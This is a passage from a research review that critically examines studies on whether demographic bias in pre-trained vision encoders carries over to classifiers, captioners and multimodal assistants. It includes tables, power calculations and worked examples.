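To test whether chest X-ray classifiers rely on demographic information, Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed that information and looked at what changed. They used three frozen encoders: BiomedCLIP, which was trained with text, and DINOv2 and RAD-DINO, which were not. They did not include a network trained from scratch.

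Linear probes could predict sex and race from the features of all three encoders, but least well from those of BiomedCLIP, the only one trained with text. For sex, the AUC was 0.89 with BiomedCLIP, 0.98 with DINOv2 and 1.00 with RAD-DINO. For race, it was 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78. This doesn't show that training with text makes sex and race harder to predict, because there were only three encoders and they also differ in training images and size.

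Askari and Golnari then used a method called LEACE to remove the sex, race and age information that a linear classifier can read. They trained small neural networks on the original and the altered features, and measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with disease whom a classifier labels healthy. The table shows how much higher this share was than in the reference group. The reference group was patients aged 60 to 80 for age and white patients for race.

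| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | After | RAD-DINO, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 points | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 points | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The age gaps narrowed with both encoders, but AUC fell by one to two points. The change for Black patients was inconclusive. However, for patients over 80, BiomedCLIP's underdiagnosis rate went from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it.

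This result is better evidence that the diagnoses relied on age than a probe for age would be, because removing the information changed them. But it doesn't isolate the effect of age, since LEACE also removed sex and race. The removed features may also have carried medical information, as some diseases are more common at certain ages. Nonlinear classifiers could still recover much of the demographic information, and a small neural network predicted sex from RAD-DINO's altered features with an AUC of 0.99.

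Nor does the experiment show where the reliance on age came from, since the task labels alone could have produced it.

### Training more than a linear layer

Developers often want better accuracy than a linear probe gives, with less computation than full fine-tuning requires. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a middle option. It trains a small number of weights, often in an added module called an adapter, and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged.

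Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared three ways to adapt a frozen RAD-DINO. The first used only linear classifiers, the second added a small neural network with about 600,000 weights, and the third added an attention module with about 38 million weights that combined features from four of the encoder's layers. RAD-DINO was trained without text, and the study included no model trained from scratch.

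The attention module was the most accurate on all eight diagnostic labels. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.855, against 0.812 for the small network and 0.791 for the linear classifiers. But its effect on differences between groups was inconsistent. For example, the racial gap narrowed for lung lesions, while the differences for pneumonia became more consistently large.

These gaps were not consistently larger when race was easier to predict from the features. A probe could predict whether a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.880 when the attention module used only early layers of the encoder, and 0.951 when it used late layers. Yet some of the largest racial gaps in diagnosis occurred with the early layers.

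It is harder to compare how easily race can be read from the features across the three methods, because the probes differed. Probes on the linear and small-network versions received fixed features, while probes on the attention module could learn which parts of the image to focus on. This added flexibility may explain some of the apparent increase in racial information. Gupta and colleagues also compared groups only by AUC, so they could not have detected the kind of gap that Lotfinia and colleagues found at a shared threshold.

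## Correlations between encoder bias and task bias across many models

More than a hundred CLIP models are publicly available, so a researcher can measure bias in each encoder and in the system built on it, then calculate whether the two are correlated. The result depends on how many models the researcher includes and how much they differ. It also depends on whether the researcher calculates the correlation across models, or across pictures or words within one model, because these correlations measure different things.

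### Retrieval without further training

Encoder bias and task bias should be most closely related in zero-shot use, because the encoder is applied to the task without further training. Ghate and colleagues tested this with two sizes of CLIP and with BLIP-2. They used 1,000 faces for each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women). Each face was a computer-made blend of two photographs.

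They scored how much more strongly the model associated each face with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences closest to each face from a list of 20,000, each built around one word, and averaged the pleasantness ratings that people had given those words. For each group of 1,000 faces, they calculated the rank correlation between the association scores and the average ratings. Three more experiments varied the input and what the model retrieved.

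| Starting point | What the model retrieved | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Pleasant or unpleasant words | 0.81 |
| Group names, such as "Black Woman" | Pleasant or unpleasant pictures | 0.78 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant pictures | Group names | 0.91 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant words | Faces | 0.78 |

The 114 correlations averaged 0.83. These included some baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The strength of the correlation varied by group. For instance, when BLIP-2 retrieved pictures from group names, the correlation was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men.

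High correlations are unsurprising because both measures use the same similarities between faces and words. The association score uses a face's similarity to 50 of the 20,000 words, and retrieval ranks all 20,000 by their similarity to the face. Ghate and colleagues respond that the relationship is not trivial, since it differs so much between groups. They acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causation.

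The correlations also miss an important part of the bias, the differences between groups. On average, the encoders placed Black women closest to unpleasant words and Asian women closest to pleasant ones, but each correlation for faces compares pictures within one group. If a model moved every picture of a Black woman the same distance towards unpleasant words, neither the order of those pictures nor the correlation would change. The study is good evidence that an association test predicts what the same encoder will retrieve, but it cannot show whether a more biased encoder leads to a more biased system after further training.

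### One CLIP model and two systems that use it

Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, compared performance gaps across three tasks. They tested CLIP; Detic, which detects objects; and LSeg, which assigns a class to every pixel. Detic and LSeg both use CLIP's text vectors to represent class names. The test set had 25,215 photographs showing either men or women, with labels for 408 kinds of object.

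All three models recognised many objects better in pictures of one gender. For example, they recognised neckties better in pictures of men. For many objects, the gap had the same direction in all three models. The gaps nearly vanished in the average over all objects, because those favouring men offset those favouring women. On many objects, the confidence of Detic and LSeg also matched their accuracy better for one gender.

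The shared pattern could come from CLIP's text vectors. In support of this, Hall and colleagues found that many of the largest gaps matched gender associations in word2vec, an older model trained only on text. But the three models were also tested on the same images, some of which had misleading labels. Annotators had labelled halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties, so a model that recognised only ordinary neckties would do worse on pictures of women. On a second dataset, COCO, CLIP still had gaps of more than five points in the same direction for 20 objects, and Detic did for 15, so odd labels in one dataset are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the study included only one CLIP model, so it could not compare the results with those from a less biased encoder.

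### What predicts bias in 131 encoders

A correlation across models is informative only if the encoders differ in bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) applied 26 association tests to 131 CLIP models, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. Each test measured which of two groups lay closer to pleasant words or pictures. Some compared people by race, gender or age, and others compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons.

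A regression separated the influence of the pre-training data from that of the model's design and size. The choice of dataset had a significant effect, but the number of weights, the type of network and the number of training examples did not. Models trained on the DFN datasets, for which a neural network selected the image-text pairs, had effect sizes 0.61 higher on average than models trained on CC12M, whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic word for a person.

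The "downstream performance" in the title is average accuracy on 35 zero-shot tasks, so the study doesn't measure task bias. More accurate models had stronger associations for flowers and insects (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69) and for instruments and weapons (0.71 to 0.82). The results for people were mixed. In tests using only images, racial bias rose with accuracy (0.35). In two of the gender tests, more accurate models leaned more towards linking men with pleasantness (−0.51 and −0.27). Most correlations for race and age were not significant.

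Datasets can rank quite differently under a different measure of bias. Sarridis and colleagues also found that training data predicted bias more consistently than model size did, but they measured accuracy for the worst-off group. On the CelebA hair-colour task, models trained on DFN-5B had the highest average worst-group accuracy of any dataset, 86.2%, although the DFN family, which includes DFN-5B, was the most biased by the other measure. A researcher who correlates encoder bias with task bias could therefore get opposite answers depending on the measure used.

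Their study also shows how correlations across public models can mislead. Larger models tended to do better for the worst-off group on CelebA, with a correlation of 0.48. But in 26 comparisons where only model size differed, the larger model did worse 16 times, and the average change was −0.56 points. Larger models often have better training data too, which could produce the positive correlation.

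### Ten encoders joined to one language model

Ramos and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they tested whether encoder bias carries over to multimodal assistants. From a family of 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar general accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias. They joined each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the connector between them, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions. They used the same training data and settings for all ten, so the assistants differed mainly in their encoders.

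For each encoder, the researchers measured gaps in caption retrieval and skew in image search. For each assistant, they measured gaps in question-answering accuracy and caption quality, bias amplification in its answers, and stereotyped wording in its captions (LIC). They then computed 28 rank correlations between encoder bias and assistant bias, using different combinations of these measures and protected attributes.

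None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and most were weak. The strongest, 0.61 with a p-value of 0.06, was between the encoder's bias by ethnicity and the assistant's bias by skin tone, so even it does not measure whether bias on the same protected attribute carries over from the encoder to the assistant.

Ramos and colleagues also checked whether each assistant favored the same group as its encoder, which the divergence scores cannot show. They found no consistent pattern. When an encoder retrieved captions better for lighter-skinned people, the assistant built on it did not reliably answer questions better for them, and the results for gender were similar.

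Ramos and colleagues conclude that their correlations support three earlier studies, including the retrieval study by Ghate and colleagues. That is a mistake, because the retrieval study found strong correlations. Earlier in their paper, they correctly describe it as evidence that CLIP's biases affect zero-shot tasks. The two results are compatible, since the retrieval study trained nothing and Ramos and colleagues trained a connector, but neither result supports the other.

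### What ten models can reveal

With ten models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. For various true correlations, the table shows how often a ten-model study would reach that threshold and how many models a study would need to find a significant correlation 80% of the time. The figures come from a standard approximation.

| True correlation | Chance of a significant result with ten models | Models needed for an 80% chance |
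|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | About 90 |
| 0.5 | 28% | About 30 |
| 0.7 | 60% | About 15 |

A study of this size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.5 almost three times out of four. The observed correlation of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.90, so it is compatible with either no relationship or a very strong one. Even an observed correlation of zero would not rule out a true correlation of 0.6.

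If the true correlation were 0.7 in every case, about 17 of the 28 tests should have been significant, and none were. This is reasonable evidence against a strong relationship across all these measures. The evidence would be stronger if the tests were independent, but they all used the same ten encoders and assistants, so an unrepresentative set of models could have weakened many of the correlations at once.

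Measurement noise weakens correlations further. If noise accounts for half the variation in each bias score, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. The scores are probably quite noisy, since Ramos and colleagues found that an encoder's rank depends heavily on the choice of test images.

The choice of encoders may matter even more. Matching them on accuracy was a sensible way to remove a confounding factor, but it can also remove real differences in bias. If it halved the spread of encoder bias, a correlation of 0.6 would fall to about 0.35. Ramos and colleagues looked for models with diverse bias levels, but all ten came from one family trained on subsets of the LAION-5B collection, and they differed in design, dataset size and length of training. In the study of 131 models by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, the source of the data significantly affected association bias, but design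 and dataset size did not. The ten encoders may therefore have varied mostly in ways that have little effect on bias.

A common source of data can also give all the encoders the same bias, and a correlation across models cannot detect whether a shared bias carries over. Suppose all ten encoders link nurses with women equally strongly, and all ten assistants inherit the link in full. The correlation would be zero or undefined, because there are no differences to correlate. Adding similar models would not help, since this kind of study detects only whether differences in bias carry over.

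### Do the encoders converge?

Ramos and colleagues believe the correlations were weak because the language model is frozen, so each connector has to learn to produce vectors that model can use. With enough training, they argue, the connectors' outputs become alike regardless of the encoder, and the assistants end up with similar biases. The remaining differences in bias would be random variation.

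To test this, they ran a set of photographs of people through each encoder and listed the cosine similarity of every pair of photographs. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of encoders, and repeated the procedure with the connectors' outputs. The average similarity between lists rose from 0.940 for the encoders to 0.994 for the connectors, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. They conclude that the models converge, "making pre-training bias largely irrelevant to downstream bias."

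These numbers are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the comparison doesn't subtract each list's average first. If all the similarities are positive, two lists can score close to 1 even when the pairs of photographs most alike in one list are the least alike in the other. An invented example with three photographs shows the effect.

| Pair of photographs | Encoder A | Encoder B | Connector A | Connector B |
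|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The two encoders rank the pairs in opposite orders, yet their lists have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The connectors keep these orders but move all the photographs closer together, which raises the similarity above 0.999. The real increase could therefore come partly from connectors bunching their outputs together. Subtracting the averages would show how much of the convergence remains.

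Even if connectors really converge in overall geometry, they could still differ in a way that matters for gender. For example, one connector might give every pair of photographs a similarity of 0.90, while another gives 0.92 to same-gender pairs and 0.88 to mixed pairs. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the two lists of similarities have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Yet the second connector separates men from women perfectly, and a language model could use that information, while the first provides no information about gender.

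Research on similarity measures suggests that this is a practical concern. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) examined CKA, a widely used index that also compares pairwise similarities. The researchers removed components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those that varied least. CKA detected no change until they had removed 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the remaining components had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%).

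*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) gives a mathematical reason. A component's influence on CKA depends on the square of its variance, so a component with a tenth of the variance has a hundredth of the influence. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the reverse problem, in which researchers altered several layers to produce CKA scores they chose while hardly changing the models' behaviour. Ramos and colleagues used a different index, but it has the same weakness of giving little weight to low-variance components.

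If the systems converged, the similarity scores would also not show what they had converged on. Ten assistants could converge on an unbiased result, on the language model's stereotypes, or on a bias that all ten encoders share, and only the last would be bias transfer.

The explanation remains plausible and testable. If the remaining differences between assistants are random, training the same encoder's connector several times with different random seeds should produce about as much variation in bias as switching encoders does. Correlations with encoder bias should also be stronger early in training, before the connectors converge. Ramos and colleagues cite Wang and Russakovsky's experiments as support, but Wang and Russakovsky updated the encoder's own weights, and more data did not always make the networks' biases more similar. The explanation may also apply less well to the many assistants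 whose developers train the language model too, since the language model can then adapt to the encoder.

### Using the same measure at both stages

Alternatively, a weak correlation could reflect a mismatch between the tests used to measure bias. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models in *Bias after Prompting*, noting that earlier studies often used one test before adaptation and an unrelated one afterwards.

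They used the same measure of bias throughout. Each test sentence contained two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which worker the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male, minus how often it did so when the pronoun was female. They determined the model's choice first from the probabilities it assigned to possible continuations of the sentence, and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts, with and without worked examples. Across occupations, the biases measured by these two methods had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models tested.

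However, prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so this result is more like the strong correlations in zero-shot retrieval than a contradiction of the weak ones after training. In a second, more relevant comparison, Sivakumar and colleagues applied the same measure to two base models and to versions trained further to follow instructions. The correlation was 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B, so the pattern of bias persisted even when the weights changed.

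As with the bias transfer score, a high correlation doesn't mean that bias stays equally strong. In Llama 3 70B, multiple-choice prompting cut the average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points, yet the correlation was 0.94. Instruction training reduced Mistral's average from 40.9 to 34.1 points. The models still leaned towards men or women for the same occupations, but less strongly.

These correlations are also computed across occupations within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compute theirs across models. Both results can be true at once, as an example with two hypothetical encoders shows.

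| | Carpenter, before | Nurse, before | Carpenter, after | Nurse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | +10 | −10 | +6 | −6 |
| System B | +20 | −20 | +3 | −3 |

Each system keeps its own pattern of associating carpenters with men and nurses with women, but B starts out more biased than A and ends up less biased. A study that compared occupations within each system would therefore find perfect transfer, while one that ranked the systems by bias would find that their order had reversed.

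Mismatched measures probably explain some of the weak correlations in the assistants, but not all of them. Ramos and colleagues used the same formula for performance gaps at both stages, but they applied it to caption retrieval in the encoder and to question answering or captioning in the assistant. Those tasks can respond differently to bias. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that changing the gender of the people in the examples given to a model shifted gender bias in its captions but had almost no effect on gender gaps in question answering. The study also found that standard caption-quality scores stayed nearly constant while gender bias changed substantially, so a gap in caption quality may be a poor way to detect stereotyped wording.

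The correlation also depends on how the model is adapted. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier research found some weak or negligible correlations after fine-tuning and stronger ones with prompting and in text-generation tasks. *Bias after Prompting* differed from most earlier work in both its measure and its method of adaptation, so its main result cannot show which difference was responsible.

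### What a well-powered study would need

About 30 encoders would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 reliably, and public collections contain several times that many. The main expense is training an assistant for each encoder, ideally more than once to measure how much bias varies when the encoder stays the same. The sample should include encoders from many different training datasets, because association bias differs most between datasets. Researchers could then adjust for accuracy statistically instead of keeping only models with similar scores. They should also choose a few comparisons in advance, since a correlation over ten models would have to reach about 0.85 to remain significant after a strict correction for 28 tests.

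Researchers would learn more from a small number of models by measuring many concepts in each. Girrbach and colleagues did this for CLIP and its training data, and the same approach could work for an encoder and its assistant. Researchers would use the same photographs and labels to measure the gender associations of many social categories in both, then calculate how well the associations match.

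A strong match between an assistant's bias and its encoder's would not by itself show that the encoder is responsible, because the assistant could have learned the same stereotypes from its language model. If the encoder is responsible, each assistant's pattern of bias should match its own encoder's better than it matches the other encoders'. Stereotypes from a shared language model or shared task data would make each assistant resemble all the encoders about equally. This comparison would still miss biases common to all the encoders. Detecting those would require comparing at least one encoder with much less of the bias, such as one trained on balanced data, with an otherwise identical encoder trained on the original data.

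## Captioning systems and multimodal assistants built on a pre-trained encoder

Researchers can take one complete system and change what its encoder passes on, or trace a bias through the system's components. This takes less compute than training an assistant for every encoder. If debiasing the encoder's vectors makes captions less stereotyped while the task data stay the same, the encoder's bias must have been reaching the captions. Most of these studies are small, and they provide better evidence of where developers can repair a bias than of where it began.

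### Debiased vectors in a captioning system

Ali and colleagues used CLIP-CAP, in which a connector converts CLIP's vector for an image into input for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that writes the caption. They kept CLIP frozen and trained the connector and a few layers of GPT-2 on COCO. They rejected a version that trained only the connector because it performed poorly on images unlike those in its training data.

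To debias the vectors they used fair PCA, the method that removes linear correlations between features and a protected attribute. Let x be an image's vector, z its gender label, and U a matrix that projects x onto the directions the method keeps. Any linear function of the projected vector has the form wᵀUᵀx, and its covariance with gender is wᵀUᵀ Cov(x, z). This is zero for every w only if

Uᵀ Cov(x, z) = 0.

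With two groups, Cov(x, z) points along the difference between the groups' average vectors, so the method discards that direction. It then keeps the remaining directions along which the images vary most, as ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) does.

Suppose the average vector is (0.6, 0.2) for men and (0.2, 0.5) for women. The difference is (0.4, −0.3). Removing each vector's component along this difference moves both averages to (0.312, 0.416), so any linear score has the same average for both groups.

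With two groups, fair PCA removes only one direction from the embedding, so the encoder's other information remains. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 63.8% both before and after fair PCA for gender. Another method, which deletes the individual coordinates that reveal the most about gender, reduced accuracy to 55.4% when it deleted 112 of the 512 coordinates.

The untreated captioner was biased. It described a woman fixing a light fixture as holding a blow-dryer, and a woman repairing a car as "kneeling over a car", while it described a man doing the same as "fixing a car". Ali and colleagues also counted words in captions of pictures of people at work, using CLIP to label gender. The word "chef" appeared in the captions for 36% of the male chefs and 17% of the female ones. "Kitchen" appeared slightly more often for the women (45% against 40%), so a failure to recognise the setting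 doesn't explain the difference. Standard caption-quality scores showed no gap between men and women, so they didn't detect this bias.

Ali and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to replace gendered words in the COCO training captions with neutral ones. This largely fixed the misgendering, and some captions for women began to mention hospitals where appropriate. The second was to debias CLIP's vectors with fair PCA or the coordinate-deleting method. They describe the effect of debiasing only in combination with neutral captions, which seemed to produce more medical words for women. One caption changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

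On this evidence, changing the training captions did more than debiasing the vectors. Part of that improvement is automatic, since a captioner trained to write "person" has little opportunity to get someone's gender wrong. The extra medical words are more interesting because they suggest that gender information in CLIP's vectors had influenced how the system described women's jobs. But the comparison uses only a few hand-picked images and gives no counts, and nobody reported results for debiased vectors with ordinary captions. A measure such as LIC, which tests how gendered the remaining wording is, would have given a firmer answer.

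### Changing the vector only at test time

Ali and colleagues trained their captioner on the debiased vectors, so it could adapt to them. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead changed the vectors given to a captioner that had already been trained, on captioned web images. This captioner was ClipCap, the same system Ali and colleagues used, though they spell its name differently.

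BendVLM corrects the vector of a text query, such as "a photo of a nurse", in two steps. First, it has a language model write versions of the query with "male nurse" and "female nurse", and removes from the query's vector the directions in which these versions differ from the original. It uses new directions for every query, because what separates a male nurse from a female nurse may differ from what separates a baby boy from a baby girl. The resulting vector can still be closer to pictures of one gender, so the second step finds the 100 most relevant reference pictures for each gender and moves the vector as little as possible until it is equally similar, on average, to both sets.

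For captioning, the team picked 20 images with notably negative or harmful captions. After debiasing, they judged six captions less harmful, three more harmful and 11 unchanged. If each of the nine changes were equally likely to help or harm, six or more would be improvements about 25% of the time. The selection also favours the method, because when every caption starts out bad, almost any change to the vectors is likely to improve some of them.

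A larger test used 1,600 FairFace portraits whose captions contained a word from a list of negative terms, which included "murder" and "prison" but also "anime", "pregnant" and "surprised". CLIP itself scored the captions for negative sentiment.

| FairFace category | Original captions | After BendVLM |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.640 | 0.355 |
| East Asian | 0.495 | 0.290 |
| Latino | 0.568 | 0.360 |
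| Southeast Asian | 0.534 | 0.321 |
| Black | 0.525 | 0.309 |
| Indian | 0.656 | 0.385 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.624 | 0.355 |

With BendVLM, the gap in average negativity scores between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups fell from 0.161 to 0.095, and Gerych and colleagues conclude that sentiment became more equal between races. But the scores themselves fell by about 41% on average, and the gap shrank by the same proportion. The highest group's score was 1.33 times the lowest group's both before and after. BendVLM made these captions less negative for all groups, with little sign that it treated the groups more alike. The averages include only people who had received a negative caption, so they don't show how often each group received one.

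A random change of the same size to the vectors would have been a useful control. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the captions improved because the vectors lost racial information or because they no longer resembled those ClipCap had learned to caption.

Reducing bias on one attribute can also increase it on another. In a separate test on image search, debiasing for gender raised the racial divergence of the results from 0.606 to 0.837. The first of the two corrections caused the increase, since the second alone left the divergence at 0.594.

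Gerych and colleagues chose ClipCap because it receives only CLIP's final vector. Assistants such as LLaVA receive a sequence of vectors, one for each patch of the image, and gender information could be spread across many of them. A correction that works in ClipCap might therefore be much less effective in an assistant.

### Debiasing one component at a time

Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, looked for the component that carries the bias by training one part of a model on less stereotyped data while freezing the rest. They reasoned that the part whose training reduces bias most must be the most biased. They applied this method to CLIP and to PaliGemma 2, a Google model that joins a different image encoder, SigLIP, to a language model.

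The training data were celebrity portraits with captions, chosen to contradict stereotypes about features such as beards, smiles and fringes. The test was VisoGender, a set of photographs of people at work. The model must identify the gender of one person or of two people in different roles. The table gives accuracy for men and women.

| Model and part trained | One person, men / women | Two people, men / women |
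|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 91% / 97% | 41% / 65% |
| CLIP, text encoder | 91% / 97% | 48% / 65% |
| CLIP, image encoder | 97% / 97% | 54% / 62% |
| CLIP, both | 97% / 97% | 60% / 66% |
| PaliGemma 2, none | 46% / 79% | 45% / 90% |
| PaliGemma 2, language model | 98% / 99% | 78% / 72% |
| PaliGemma 2, image encoder | 39% / 42% | 47% / 65% |
| PaliGemma 2, both | 97% / 98% | 86% / 76% |

Training CLIP's image encoder closed more of the gap than training its text encoder, while in PaliGemma 2, training the language model closed more of it. Kavuri and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more biased on its vision side and PaliGemma 2 on its text side.

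The results for PaliGemma 2 show why a smaller gap is poor evidence of less bias. Training its image encoder cut the gender gap in accuracy on images of one person from 33 points to 3, almost as much as training the language model did. But accuracy fell to an average of 40%, about the same for both genders and below the 50% that guessing between them would give.

Another problem is that the portraits' captions contain words such as "he" and "she", so training on them teaches a model to recognise gender as well as to avoid stereotypes. PaliGemma 2's accuracy for men more than doubled when its language model was trained on the portraits and captions, but it may only have learned how to answer the question. Kavuri and colleagues also note that the language model has about five times as many weights as the image encoder, which gives its training more scope to change the outcome.

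They report that the pattern held across methods, but only one of the two alternatives they tried supports this. That method used about a third of the data and ranked the components in the same order, although CLIP's gap for pairs of people did not fall below its original 24 points. The other method subtracted the weight changes produced by training on stereotyped portraits from CLIP's weights. Average accuracy then fell below 50% in every version. On pairs, changing the text encoder gave the smallest gap, but the model was then correct for about 10% of the men and 2% of the women.

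Even a flawless version of this experiment would show only where best to fix the bias, which may not be where it originates. For example, a language model could learn to ignore a misleading cue that the image encoder still produces.

*Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) used causal mediation analysis to estimate how much each component of GLIP, a text-guided object detector, contributes to gender bias. The method, which requires no retraining, hides or swaps the gender information in the input, lets that change affect only one component, and measures how much the predictions change. The image encoder contributed more to the bias than the text encoder or the layers that combine the two.

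This measures how information about gender reaches a prediction. A photograph usually shows a person's gender more clearly than a list of objects to detect does, so the information would come mainly through the image encoder even if the link between gender and objects had formed elsewhere.

### Tracing gender through an assistant's layers

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* reports the most detailed attempt to trace such associations inside assistants. The researchers generated pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, 60 for each, and checked that nothing showed the person's gender. They studied four assistants and ran most of the detailed tests on Qwen2-VL-7B.

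An assistant's language model processes an image as a sequence of visual tokens, each a vector for one patch, alongside the words of the question. The vectors change at every layer. To measure their gender association, the researchers converted each token at a given layer into the space of the model's word vectors and found the 20 closest words in a balanced list of male and female terms. The score is

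LALS = (number of female words − number of male words) / 20.

A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores +0.4. The score for a whole image is the average of the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction, which keeps a large plain background from hiding the signal.

The score passed several checks. Pictures without people scored +0.001 on average, and shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal. A separate linear probe, trained on pictures of people whose gender was visible, correlated moderately with the score on the ambiguous pictures (0.52).

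Male associations, such as those for firefighters, persisted or grew from the first layers to the last, while female associations, such as those for florists, peaked around the middle and then faded. Instruction tuning strengthened this fading in Qwen2-VL but didn't create it.

The researchers tested whether the language model was the source of the gender associations by giving it occupation names as text, without images. The female association for "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" now grew in the late layers. They infer that the gender associations originate in the vision encoder.

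The control doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that the model treats images and words differently, but the scores for both come from layers of the language model. The late fading must also happen in those layers, because the encoder runs before them.

The text-only result suggests that the female associations could also come from the language model. If the word "nurse" is enough to produce one, the language model could also produce one when the encoder conveys only "hospital" and "scrubs". When the researchers changed the colour of clothing, pink scrubs more than doubled the nurses' female score compared with blue ones. The encoder must pass on the colour for this to happen, but the language model could have learned from text that pink suggests women.

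Associations already present in the earliest layers would be better evidence that the encoder contributes, and the associations for male-dominated occupations do appear there. But the researchers warn that this kind of measurement is least reliable in early layers. Measuring the encoder's own output, or replacing the encoder while keeping the language model fixed, would test the claim more directly. Ramos and colleagues made such replacements in their study of ten encoders and found no significant correlation between encoder bias and assistant bias.

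The evidence that the internal associations affect answers is stronger. The researchers removed a gender direction from the visual tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL and asked the model to guess the gender of the person in each picture. The share of nurses it called female fell from 65% (13 pictures) to 30% (six). For librarians the share fell only from 50% to 40%, and for firefighters it stayed at zero.

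The reverse experiment used three occupations that the model usually labelled male. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The gender information in the visual tokens can therefore determine the answer, regardless of where that information came from.

### The case for the language model

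Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, attribute the bias to the language model instead. They argue that its stereotypes override what the image shows, as when an assistant calls a female guard a man. Their remedy requires no retraining. It changes attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens while processing others, so that the model draws more on the image when processing text.

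LLaVA described 5,000 people, half of them women. The table includes only descriptions that named a gender.

| Attention allowed | Descriptions naming a gender | Share male |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| Among text tokens only | 244 | 63.1% |
| Among visual tokens only | 466 | 44.6% |
| Text draws on the image | 4,791 | 48.1% |
| Both directions between text and image | 4,518 | 46.9% |

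The model leaned towards men when it could use only text, which fits the idea that the language model defaults to male. But in that condition it named a gender for fewer than 5% of the people, and those cases may be unusual. The recommended pattern also did not bring the totals closer to an even split than normal attention had.

The study's main bias score is harder to interpret. The formula gives 0 for a correct gender and 1 for a wrong one, yet in the main results, scores near 1 count as the least biased. The method's causal diagram also assumes that bias comes from language. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they postulated its links and did not discover them from data. All the attention patterns used the same encoder, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether a less biased encoder would help.

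*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) proposes replacing the features that reveal most about a protected attribute with values from cases where the attribute is hard to predict. In one example, CLIP-CAP then describes a surfer as "a person". In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA. The score on COCO hardly changed, from 0.671 to 0.677, and accuracy on an object recognition test stayed at 82.63%. Either LLaVA depends little on the replaced features, or the method changed too little of what LLaVA receives.

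### Bias inside a model and bias in its output

These disagreements arise partly because the tests measure different things. A model's internal vectors can encode an association that does not appear in its outputs, so testing the vectors and testing the outputs can give opposite results for the same system.

When asked to describe what the person was doing in the ambiguous pictures of workers, the two Qwen assistants and InternVL2.5 used neutral language almost every time. These descriptions concealed a bias toward guessing male. When asked to guess the person's gender, all four assistants called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Every assistant also labelled more than 80% of the florists male, even though the middle layers associated florists with women.

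How much bias a model expresses also depends on whether it receives information as text or as an image. *Melange* (2026) takes an established set of text questions about social groups, in which the fair response is often to decline to judge, and shows the group in a picture instead of naming it. This lowered fairness scores by 0.291 on average. The models recognised the depicted attributes 90% to 95% of the time, so recognition errors don't explain the drop. About three quarters of their biased answers matched the human stereotype. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) reports a similar contrast for GPT-4o in educational settings, with negligible bias when the model was given text descriptions of students and much more when it was given pictures, especially for race, social class and health.

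The extra bias may come from the image encoder, but it may also arise because developers trained these models more thoroughly to avoid stereotypes in response to text than to images. *Edu-MMBias* favours a similar explanation, in which images bypass safeguards that suppress stereotypes the model has already learned.

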